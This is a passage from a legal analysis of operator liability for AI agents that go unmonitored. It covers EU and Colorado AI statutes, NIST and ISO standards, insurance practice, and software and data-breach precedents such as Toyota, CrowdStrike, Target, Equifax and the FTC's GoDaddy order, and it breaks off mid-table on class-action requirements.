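A statute that demands only "reasonable care" doesn't help the plaintiff much either, because the jury still has to decide what was reasonable. Negligence per se is most useful when the legislature has named the precaution, as New York had with the buggy's lights. Courts generally treat a safety statute as a minimum, so an operator that obeyed it may still have been negligent.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

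The European Union's AI Act specifies precautions, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The high-risk rules would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not normally a retailer's refund agent.

Three articles divide the work of logging:

- Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
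- Article 19 requires the provider, roughly the developer, to keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the operator to monitor the system and keep the logs under its own control, also for at least six months.

Article 12 addresses products that never generate a trace. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, bases its suggested logging schedule on Articles 12 and 26. The schedule lists what the system logs, where the logs are stored, how long the operator keeps them and how the operator can produce them on request.

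The monitoring duty in the European Commission's *Article 26* is more demanding than the logging duty. The operator must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

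The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short when a lawsuit may depend on them. A job applicant who learns after eight months that an agent wrongly rejected her may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, however, and data-protection law may require a different one.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. Compliance guides that still give August 2026 as the deadline are out of date.

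Once the duties apply, German courts will have to decide whether they support private claims. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaching a law meant to protect others, which resembles negligence per se. It can also cover purely financial losses, which ordinary German negligence law generally does not. If courts treat Article 26 as a protective law, someone who lost money because an operator ignored its high-risk system could have a claim that would otherwise fail. (Claims against manufacturers for defective software come under the separate EU Product Liability Directive.)

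The AI Act could be evidence in an American court that a precaution is feasible, though the court would not treat a breach of the Act as negligence per se. For example, an operator that logs its hiring agent's work in Munich would find it hard to argue that the same logging is impractical in Chicago.

### What Colorado removed from its AI Act

Colorado went further than any other American state toward writing reasonable care for AI into a statute, but later retreated. The original law (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required operators of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Operators also had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and check it yearly for discrimination. The impact assessment had to describe how the operator monitored the system after deployment.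 An operator that discovered discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, repealed all of this and replaced it with a narrower law. The law firm Davis Polk lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments among the elements the bill dropped. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Operators must tell consumers about the technology, explain adverse outcomes within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

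The law's remaining provisions on monitoring are mostly indirect. Developers must give operators instructions for monitoring, but the law does not generally require operators to follow them. Operators must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for three years after a decision. The bill's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes that reduced risk. The EU minimum is only six months, but a changelog shows only which version of an agent was running, not why it turned someone down, which a trace could show.

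| | EU AI Act, Article 26 | Colorado's 2024 Act | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the operator | Required, based on the provider's instructions | Yearly review for discrimination | No general duty |
| Records | Automatic logs, at least six months | Impact assessments, three years after final deployment | Proof of compliance, three years after the decision |
| Status in December 2026 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Repealed before it applied | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

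The repeal changed less for private lawsuits than this list suggests. Under the 2024 Act, an operator that complied was presumed to have used reasonable care, but only in enforcement actions by the attorney general. The Act also offered a defense tied to recognized risk frameworks. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the Act left other legal claims and defenses unaffected. Plaintiffs mainly lost a legislature's endorsement of risk programs and yearly reviews as part of reasonable care.

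The new law leaves private claims under existing law intact, and complying with it is not a defense to them. It also creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure, record-keeping and consumer-rights provisions. A plaintiff might still cite a violation in an ordinary negligence case, but the operator could reply that this would allow private enforcement indirectly. Courts have not yet had to decide whether plaintiffs can use violations this way. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the state's law department in the first year, so public enforcement may be modest.

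It may also start late. The attorney general must adopt rules before the law takes effect, and they were still an interim draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The AI company xAI has also challenged the 2024 Act in court. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce that Act or any replacement until the court can rule on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the formal rulemaking to file the request.

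The new law may influence negligence cases most through its definition of human review. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, be trained for the task and not default to the system's output. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, 2027, contain a similar test. A business counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the output, actually analyzes it and has the power to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A plaintiff could cite these tests against an operator whose reviewers approve thousands of an agent's actions.

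### NIST and ISO standards

Technical standards fill in some of what the statutes leave out. In most American courts, an expert may cite a recognized voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful business would do. The jury can still decide that reasonable care required more or less than the standard. Three documents matter most for operators who monitor AI agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework organizes risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and recommends monitoring a system's behavior in production and planning for incidents. It does not specify how quickly operators should detect faults or what their logs should contain. A plaintiff could use it to show that monitoring is a recognized part of AI risk management, but not to show that a retailer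 should have caught a fault on day one instead of day six.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system. Unlike the NIST framework, it supports certification by an outside auditor. Its controls include monitoring systems in operation and recording event logs, at least while a system is in use. An organization may omit a control if it justifies doing so. A justification for omitting logging could become an important document in a lawsuit because it would show that the operator had considered logging and decided against it.

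ISO/IEC 24970 is the technical standard most relevant to the question a court would face about an agent's records. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It is still a draft, so an operator can reasonably argue that no settled international standard specifies what to record. That argument will be weaker for conduct after the final version is published.

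A legislature can give a standard more force by attaching a legal presumption to it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes a May 2025 version of a bill under which courts would have presumed that a developer had exercised reasonable care if an approved body had certified its AI. The injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes the signed law as setting criteria for designating independent verification organizations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from performing covered audits from that date. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing.

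### Could the White House accord become evidence of custom?

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Under the first deadlines, reported in Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

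Breaking a voluntary accord is not negligence per se, so the accord would influence a private suit through industry custom. A court can expect a precaution that not everyone takes, as it did in *The T.J. Hooper*. If six of the largest AI companies have outside auditors check their controls, a plaintiff suing another large developer over its agents could cite that as evidence that such audits are practical.

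The argument is much weaker against an ordinary operator. A haulage firm with one invoicing agent is in a different business from OpenAI, faces smaller risks and has less money to spend on auditors. The accord might still affect such firms indirectly if the six companies pass their controls on to customers through contracts or product settings. If an agent comes with logging on by default, an operator that turns it off would have to explain why.

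Timing also limits the accord's use. As of early December, the deadlines are still ahead and the minimum standards do not exist, so the companies' promises are not yet an established practice. Federal evidence rules also generally bar plaintiffs from proving negligence by pointing to precautions the defendant took after the injury. A new audit program at one of the six companies would therefore be poor evidence about a failure in July 2026.

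A signatory that breaks its own promise is in a weaker position, but the breach may still not prove negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A company could argue that its commitments under the accord also demand more than reasonable care. This makes some sense as policy, since companies would promise less if every ambitious promise became a legal minimum. The accord therefore seems more likely to influence suits against large developers after 2027 than to set a general standard for operators.

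### How insurers impose precautions

An insurer can require a precaution without waiting for a legislature or a court. Before selling a policy, the insurer can ask about the applicant's controls in a questionnaire. It can then make a control a condition of coverage, charge more where the control is missing, or exclude the risk.

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent buys insurance against claims for the agent's mistakes. Without the $60,000 monitor, the retailer could owe customers at least $79,800 a year on average, the losses the monitor would have prevented. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the retailer has little financial reason to buy the monitor. If the insurer takes $79,800 off the premium for retailers that have one, buying it leaves the retailer $19,800 better off. The discount works only if the insurer can verify that the monitor exists and that someone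 responds to its alerts.

A company that gives wrong answers on a cyber insurance questionnaire can lose its coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that, when applying for coverage, the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The parties agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. An operator could lose its coverage in the same way if it tells an insurer that people review all its agents' payments when nobody does.

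Businesses buy liability insurance largely to cover their own carelessness, and a broad exclusion for failing to maintain precautions can remove much of that protection. After the hospital network Cottage Health settled a data-breach suit for $4.125 million, its insurer, Columbia Casualty, sued in 2015 to recover the money. The policy excluded losses from failing to maintain the security practices described in the application. A court dismissed the case because the parties had not first tried to resolve the dispute out of court, so it did not decide whether the exclusion applied.

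The main change for AI in 2026 has been outright exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI. Another removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to claims over products and completed work. Most current agents run on generative models, so an insurer could invoke these exclusions after many agent failures. Each insurer chooses whether to add them, so an operator can only tell from its own policy whether they apply.

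The exclusions would change little for the refund agent, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses. Claims for such losses usually fall under professional liability policies, also called errors-and-omissions insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for those policies and for policies that protect company directors.

An exclusion leaves the operator to pay for the harm from its own funds, which gives a solvent business a stronger reason to be careful but doesn't require any monitoring. A small company with few assets may go without insurance and close if something goes badly wrong, leaving the injured person with little compensation. Coverage that depends on specific controls is more likely to improve monitoring. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, offers this kind of coverage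 for agents and ties it to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The market is young, and insurers have little claims history from which to learn which controls reduce losses.

Jurors will rarely hear about an operator's insurance terms. Federal evidence rules bar the parties from using the existence or absence of liability insurance to prove negligence, although a court may admit such evidence for another purpose. Insurers therefore influence the standard of care mainly by making a precaution common. If most insurers required traces for agents that move money, an operator without traces would look unusual even to a jury that knew nothing about its policy.

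### Do standards produce safety or paperwork?

An operator can meet many of these requirements by adopting a risk policy, appointing a committee and obtaining a certificate, even if nobody reads the alerts. ISO/IEC 42001 certification concerns how an organization manages AI, so a certified retailer could still take 20 days to notice a faulty refund agent.

In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that judges in federal employment-discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 increasingly treated the existence of anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures as a sign of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. If judges treated AI governance programs the same way, operators would have more reason to spend on documentation before spending on detecting problems.

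Negligence law offers some protection against compliance that exists only on paper, because meeting a standard is normally only evidence of reasonable care and the plaintiff can examine what the operator actually did. An article by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how compliance on paper might differ from practice under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. Companies point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, but they need evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in and the escalation route, along with a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many mid-sized companies have retention policies but cannot show that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

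A policy that nobody follows can hurt the operator because it shows that the operator understood the risk. If the retailer's manual requires someone to check refund alerts within an hour and its logs show that they went unread for 19 days, the manual helps the plaintiff. But an ignored policy counts against the operator only if plaintiffs get far enough to see the logs and judges and jurors look past the certificate. The employment cases give some reason to doubt that they always will.

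## What courts did with earlier software failures and data breaches

Courts have decided very little about AI agents, but they have heard cases about faulty software for decades and about stolen data for about twenty years. Software suppliers have mostly avoided paying for the losses their bugs caused, while companies that let thieves take people's data have often had to pay. Regulators have also ordered some of those companies to log and monitor their systems.

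### Why software suppliers have often avoided liability

The biggest obstacle for plaintiffs has been the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the manufacturer of the ships' turbines, which had malfunctioned but damaged only themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the companies and left such losses to contract law, because a business can negotiate a warranty or buy insurance in case a machine fails.

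Courts apply a similar rule to people who have no contract with the defendant, mainly because financial losses can spread widely. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 forced thousands of households to move out for months, and local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because it saw no workable way to decide which businesses deserved compensation.

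Liability for an AI agent's mistake therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm it causes. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the loss is purely financial. If it switches off a pharmacy's refrigerators and spoils the medicine, it has damaged property, and the economic loss rule doesn't apply. Deleted files are harder to classify because courts disagree about whether data is property.

Software licenses usually protect the supplier further. The construction company M.A. Mortenson used bidding software with a bug that made one of its bids $1.95 million too low. The supplier, Timberline, knew about the bug and had given some customers a fix. But the license limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software, and Washington's highest court enforced that limit in 2000. An operator that buys an agent on similar terms might have to compensate an injured outsider in full, because the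 outsider never agreed to the license, and then recover only its subscription fee from the developer.

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of negligence, but plaintiffs have struggled to use this law too, because courts have doubted whether software is a product. An influential 1998 summary of American law defines a product as tangible personal property, along with other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. A man released under that system allegedly murdered someone days later. The court held that the algorithm was not a product, partly because it provided information and recommendations.

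More recent cases have gone the other way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the developer of a chatbot after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed, along with a negligence claim. According to Fathom, an AI governance organization, the negligence claim rested on the allegation that the developers knew about the risks. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that suppliers put on the market after December 9, 2026, but it does not compensate purely financial losses.

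Treating software as a product mainly affects developers. A retailer that uses an agent to issue refunds isn't selling the agent, so the retailer's liability will still usually depend on negligence or contract.

### The Toyota verdict and the fail-safes

The economic loss rule does not protect a defendant whose software injures someone. In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped through an intersection in Eufaula, Oklahoma, and hit an embankment. Bookout was injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

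The Camry's computer read the position of the accelerator pedal and set the engine's throttle, with no cable connecting the two. Its program was divided into tasks that took turns on the processor. Michael Barr, a software expert who testified for the plaintiffs, had examined Toyota's source code. According to the consulting firm Safety Research & Strategies (2013), he concluded that the car more likely than not accelerated because one task, known at the trial as "Task X", had stopped running. Task X helped control the throttle and also ran many of the fail-safes meant to catch throttle faults. In his own summary, in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr describes a malfunction that opens the throttle while fuel injection and ignition continue normally, and that no fail-safe reliably detects.

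Another expert, Philip Koopman, criticized how Toyota had developed the software. The software had more than 10,000 global variables (values that any part of a program can change), while the academic standard is zero. Toyota had also skipped peer review of the code and had not checked the code on a second processor that came from a supplier.

On October 24, 2013, the jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's claims shows that she won on product liability and lost on deceit. The jurors also found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights, which allowed them to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled the next day, before they could decide on an amount.

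The verdict does not establish a duty to monitor software. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, and Bookout did not have to prove negligence on the claim she won. Jurors also don't explain which of several alleged defects persuaded them. NASA engineers had earlier looked for a software cause and found none, though they did not rule one out.

The case still had a large effect on Toyota. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials over unintended acceleration, but none involved the defect Barr described, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). Lawyers around the country began studying his testimony for their own cases. By the end of the year, Toyota had agreed to start settlement talks in hundreds of those cases.

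Barr's criticism of the fail-safes also applies to agents. If the same task controls the throttle and checks for throttle faults, one failure can disable both functions. An operator that relies on an agent to report its own mistakes has a similar problem, and a plaintiff's expert could explain it to a jury without reading any source code.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is trying to recover a financial loss from a software supplier, which is normally much harder than recovering for a physical injury like the one in the Toyota case.

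On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed more than eight million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which would be a good detection time for most failures. But many of the crashed computers could not restart to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights and estimates its losses at more than $500 million.

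Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court for breach of contract, computer trespass, gross negligence and fraud, among other claims. It alleged that CrowdStrike had released the update with hardly any testing and without staged deployment. In a staged deployment, a supplier sends an update to a few computers, monitors them, and continues only if they keep working. An operator can do the same with a new version of an agent by giving it 1% of the work for a day. The precaution works only if someone monitors the first stage.

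On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss Delta's lawsuit. She allowed the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to continue, along with a narrower fraud claim, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). On gross negligence, she noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In the trespass claim, Delta alleges that it had opted out of automatic updates. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

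Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault is strong under the Hand formula, because testing one machine costs almost nothing and the potential loss was enormous. The allegation also supports a claim of gross negligence, which Georgia defines as failing to take even the care that an inattentive person with common sense would take. Delta needs to prove gross negligence because Georgia courts generally won't let a contract excuse it, but may well enforce a cap on damages for ordinary negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions.

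CrowdStrike still has good arguments. Ellerbe found Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive and wrote that two sophisticated companies could have contracted around it, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike also blames the slow recovery on Delta's aging systems and refusal of help. Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three.

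The ruling settles none of this, because Georgia judges may dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed. Discovery was still under way when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to April 30, 2026. That report and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from its previous annual report, show that the outage and related matters had cost the company about $196 million after insurance by then. That total includes more than legal fees, and no court had found CrowdStrike negligent when it incurred these costs.

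Passengers whose flights were delayed also sued CrowdStrike for negligence in federal court in Texas. The judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims related to airline services, and an appeals court agreed on May 20, 2026. People harmed indirectly by an airline's AI agent could face the same obstacle, but the decision has little bearing on other industries.

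Like Delta, the bankrupt cryptocurrency lender Celsius got past a motion to dismiss. In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York allowed its negligence and gross negligence claims against Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to proceed. Celsius alleged that Cloudflare had failed to secure the BadgerDAO platform's API keys, a kind of software password. It argued that Cloudflare owed a duty to everyone who helped govern the platform, including Celsius.

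Contract claims may be a simpler route for customers. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived two suits by insurers against the software company Blackbaud over a ransomware attack (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*). The insurers wanted to recover the losses of customers they had insured, and the court found that they had adequately alleged a breach of contract.

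### Why data-breach victims can often sue for negligence

The economic loss rule also prevents data breach lawsuits in some states, because someone whose data is stolen usually suffers a financial loss at most. Many courts, however, have found a way around the rule.

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees sued UPMC, a hospital group that had required them to provide Social Security numbers and bank details. Thieves had stolen the data of about 62,000 current and former employees and used some of it to file false tax returns. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that UPMC had created the risk itself by collecting the data and storing it on an internet-connected computer without adequate security. UPMC therefore owed its employees a duty of care that did not depend on any contract, and the economic loss rule did not apply.

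An injured person could make a similar argument against an agent's operator, which also chooses to create a risk. But the employees in *Dittman* had to give their employer their data. A supplier who loses a sale because someone else's AI purchasing agent made a mistake has no such relationship with the operator.

### Target and the alerts nobody acted on

The data-breach cases are the closest precedent for a duty to detect failures. In November 2013, for example, thieves used a contractor's stolen login to get into the retailer Target's network and install malware on its checkout systems. Bloomberg Businessweek later reported that a $1.6 million security system flagged the malware on November 30 and again on December 2, and that staff in Bangalore passed the alerts to headquarters in Minneapolis. Nobody there stopped the attack, and Target had turned off a feature that could have deleted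 the malware automatically.

The Justice Department contacted Target about the theft on December 12. By the time Target removed the malware three days later, the thieves had taken the details of about 40 million payment cards. Target said its team had looked at the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. The mistake may have been understandable, since security staff at a large company see a huge number of alerts, most of them harmless.

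Banks that had to replace the stolen cards sued Target for negligence. In December 2014, Judge Paul Magnuson allowed that claim to proceed because the banks had plausibly alleged that Target disabled a security feature and failed to heed the warnings. Later that month, he dismissed negligence claims by customers in some states, including California and Illinois, under those states' economic loss rules, but let claims by customers in several other states continue.

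Target settled with its customers for $10 million, with the banks for about $39 million, and with 47 states and the District of Columbia for $18.5 million, so no jury decided whether ignoring the alerts was negligent.

### Equifax and the monitor that could not see

In May 2017, attackers entered the network of Equifax, a credit bureau, through a flaw in its web software. A patch had been available since March. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the device's digital certificate had expired months earlier, so it let the traffic through uninspected. When staff installed a new certificate on July 29, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

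The Equifax attack lasted 76 days and exposed the data of about 147 million people. Most had never chosen to do business with Equifax, which collects much of its information from lenders. Outsiders harmed by a company's AI agent could be in the same position. In January 2019, a federal judge in Atlanta nevertheless allowed most of the negligence claims to continue. That July, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and potentially up to $700 million, in a settlement with federal agencies and states. The settlement also covered compensation for consumers.

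The sum cannot all be attributed to slow detection, because Equifax had also failed to install the patch and the stolen data was unusually sensitive. But the expired certificate is a useful warning for operators because Equifax had bought a monitor and still could not see the attack. An operator can test for this problem by giving its monitor a known failure, such as a simulated incorrect refund, and checking whether an alert arrives.

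### The GoDaddy order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has addressed logging and monitoring more directly than the courts have. In 2025 it finalized an order against GoDaddy, a web hosting company with about five million customers.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, GoDaddy's own policy required it to keep logs for at least a year, but in some cases it kept them for only seven days or not at all. Before 2020 it reviewed the logs of one major service only by hand and occasionally, which the FTC considered insufficient for a company of that size. It had no automated alerts for possible attacks until the spring of 2020.

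An intruder who entered in October 2019 therefore went unnoticed for six months. GoDaddy began investigating only after someone's activity inside its network took down its home page. Customers' questions alerted it to another breach in 2021 and a third in 2022. The missing logs also made the investigations harder. GoDaddy could not determine how the first intruder had got in or, in the 2021 breach, which data the attacker had taken from each of 1.2 million customers.

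The FTC's main charge was that these practices were unfair. Unfairness is a different claim from negligence, but the reasoning is similar. The agency has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits did not outweigh. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy could have fixed the problems with well-known, low-cost technology, much as a negligence plaintiff would argue under the Hand formula.

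The FTC also charged GoDaddy with deception, because the company had advertised that a security team monitored customers' sites around the clock. A company that advertises constant human oversight of its agents could face the same charge if nobody is watching them, even before an agent hurts anyone.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires GoDaddy to:

- use automated tools that support "near real-time analysis of events"
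- create and keep the logs it needs to monitor and investigate unauthorized activity
- review its logging at least once a year, taking account of industry standards and recent incidents
- have an outside assessor examine its security program, with repeat assessments every two years for 20 years

The assessor cannot rely mainly on what GoDaddy's management says, which makes it harder for the company to appear to comply when it doesn't. But the order sets no maximum detection time or fixed period for keeping logs, so GoDaddy and its assessor still have to decide what is adequate.

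### How an expectation formed with few verdicts

Data-breach cases rarely end in a verdict, but most security lawyers would now advise a company that holds sensitive data to keep logs and respond to alerts. Complaints, rulings on motions to dismiss, settlements and FTC orders have all contributed to that advice.

Plaintiffs begin by listing the precautions the company allegedly failed to take. Fathom's typical examples include addressing known vulnerabilities and encrypting sensitive information. Since outsiders can't see a company's security, some of these allegations are educated guesses. In one recent case, patients sued a medical practice after their data appeared for sale on the dark web. The Georgia Court of Appeals accepted allegations made "on information and belief" as long as they asserted specific facts, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. Once a judge allows such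 a claim to proceed, other plaintiffs can copy the allegations and cite the ruling.

Settlements and orders then turn some of the missing precautions into obligations for particular companies. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that lawyers read the FTC's settlements much as they read court decisions, to work out what the agency expects. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because it demanded a reasonable security program without specifying what the company had to do. The FTC has since written more detailed orders, which give lawyers a better guide to its expectations. That is probably why GoDaddy's order covers details such as event analysis and yearly log reviews.

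Refusals to dismiss, settlements and the FTC's order against GoDaddy are weaker authority than a body of decided cases. A refusal to dismiss a complaint doesn't establish that its allegations are true. Companies that settle usually deny wrongdoing, and GoDaddy neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. The FTC's order binds only GoDaddy, and consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. Evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that the settled claim was valid. In a negligence trial, the plaintiff would still need an expert to explain why a careful company would have kept logs, though the expert could point out that logging is common and affordable.

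Fathom worries that lawsuits are too slow to set standards for AI, because a jury might have to judge safety choices a developer made ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. This is a serious problem for questions such as which tests a developer should have run on a model, but it seems less serious for basic monitoring. Although Target's software is long out of date, companies can still learn from the case that someone must be responsible for acting on an alert.

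### Ohio's safe harbor

Ohio tries to give companies more certainty in advance. Under its Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, a company that suffers a data breach has a defense to tort claims alleging that it lacked reasonable security if it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 standards and certain federal security rules for the companies they regulate.

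The law's requirements depend on a company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a small business doesn't need the same program as a bank. When a framework changes, companies have a year to comply with the new version. Adopting a program is voluntary, and the defense does not cover breach of contract.

The safe harbor encourages monitoring indirectly, because detecting attacks is one of the main functions in NIST's framework. It also gives companies a reason to keep records, since the defendant has to prove that it followed its program. A company that required logs to be kept for a year but deleted them after seven days, as GoDaddy allegedly did, would have trouble proving that.

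Utah and Iowa have adopted similar defenses, but Connecticut protects companies with recognized programs only from punitive damages. Texas adopted a rule like Connecticut's in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

Under Ohio's approach, a company can conform to a framework and still miss an attack for months, in which case the victims may receive nothing. That outcome is easier to justify if the framework makes breaches less common. For AI agents, this would be hard to know because standards for logging their work are still in development. Ohio's law would not cover most agent failures, since it applies only to data breaches. A retailer whose agent issued thousands of wrong refunds could not use it.

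### How far the comparison with data breaches goes

Data breaches and agent failures can both continue unnoticed while the harm grows, and both may leave evidence in logs that nobody reads. In both, the injured people can't see what the company was doing. The most important difference is that a breached company is itself the victim of a crime, while an operator's own agent causes the harm.

In some ways this makes an operator easier to sue. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime, so in the Target case Judge Magnuson had to explain that the retailer had played a key part in letting the theft happen. When an agent simply malfunctions, the operator can't blame an outside criminal. If an attacker hijacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email it reads, the case is much more like a data breach.

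But agent failures can also be harder to detect. Security software often looks for people who shouldn't be in a system or programs that shouldn't be running. An agent has a valid login and permission to act, and a refund to the wrong customer may look just like a refund to the right one. Tools like those the FTC required of GoDaddy could miss the mistake, so the operator may need to check the agent's work itself, for example by comparing each refund with the original order. However, unlike a company facing intruders who try to hide what they do, an operator can often set up its agent so that every action leaves a record.

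An employee of Georgia's labor department accidentally emailed a spreadsheet containing the names and Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. In *McConnell v. Department of Labor* (2019), the Georgia Supreme Court held that the department had no duty under state negligence law to protect the information against such a disclosure. An agent could easily make the same mistake. Georgia's law may be changing, because the Court of Appeals relied on a newer federal decision more favorable to plaintiffs in the medical practice case. But a person harmed by an agent can't assume that a court will find a duty just because the operator's own system was at fault.

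Data-breach victims are also more likely to find out what happened than people harmed by an agent's mistake. Every state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data are stolen, and many lawsuits begin soon after the notices arrive. No general American law requires an operator to tell people that its agent has made a mistake. A customer whose refund is $20 short may never learn that an agent handled it, or that thousands of other customers had the same problem.

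## How class actions and shareholder suits multiply the cost of undetected failures

Suppose the retailer's faulty refund agent underpays 1,500 customers a day by $20 each. After 20 days, 30,000 customers have lost a total of $600,000, but none has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. A class action lets a few of them sue on behalf of all.

Judges often award class lawyers about a quarter of what the class recovers. In this case that would be $150,000, which might be enough to attract a lawyer. If the retailer had caught the fault after one day, the fee would be $7,500 and probably nobody would take the case. Detection time therefore affects both the size of the claim and whether anyone brings it.

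Some statutes raise the cost further by setting damages per person. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, consumers can collect between $100 and $1,000 each for a willful violation without proving how much they lost. If a tenant-screening agent committed 30,000 willful violations, damages could total at least $3 million.

### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. Every class must meet the first four requirements below. A class that seeks money usually must also meet the fifth and show that a class action is the best way to handle the dispute.

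| Requirement | What the plaintiffs must show | Log evidence that helps them | Log evidence that helps the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
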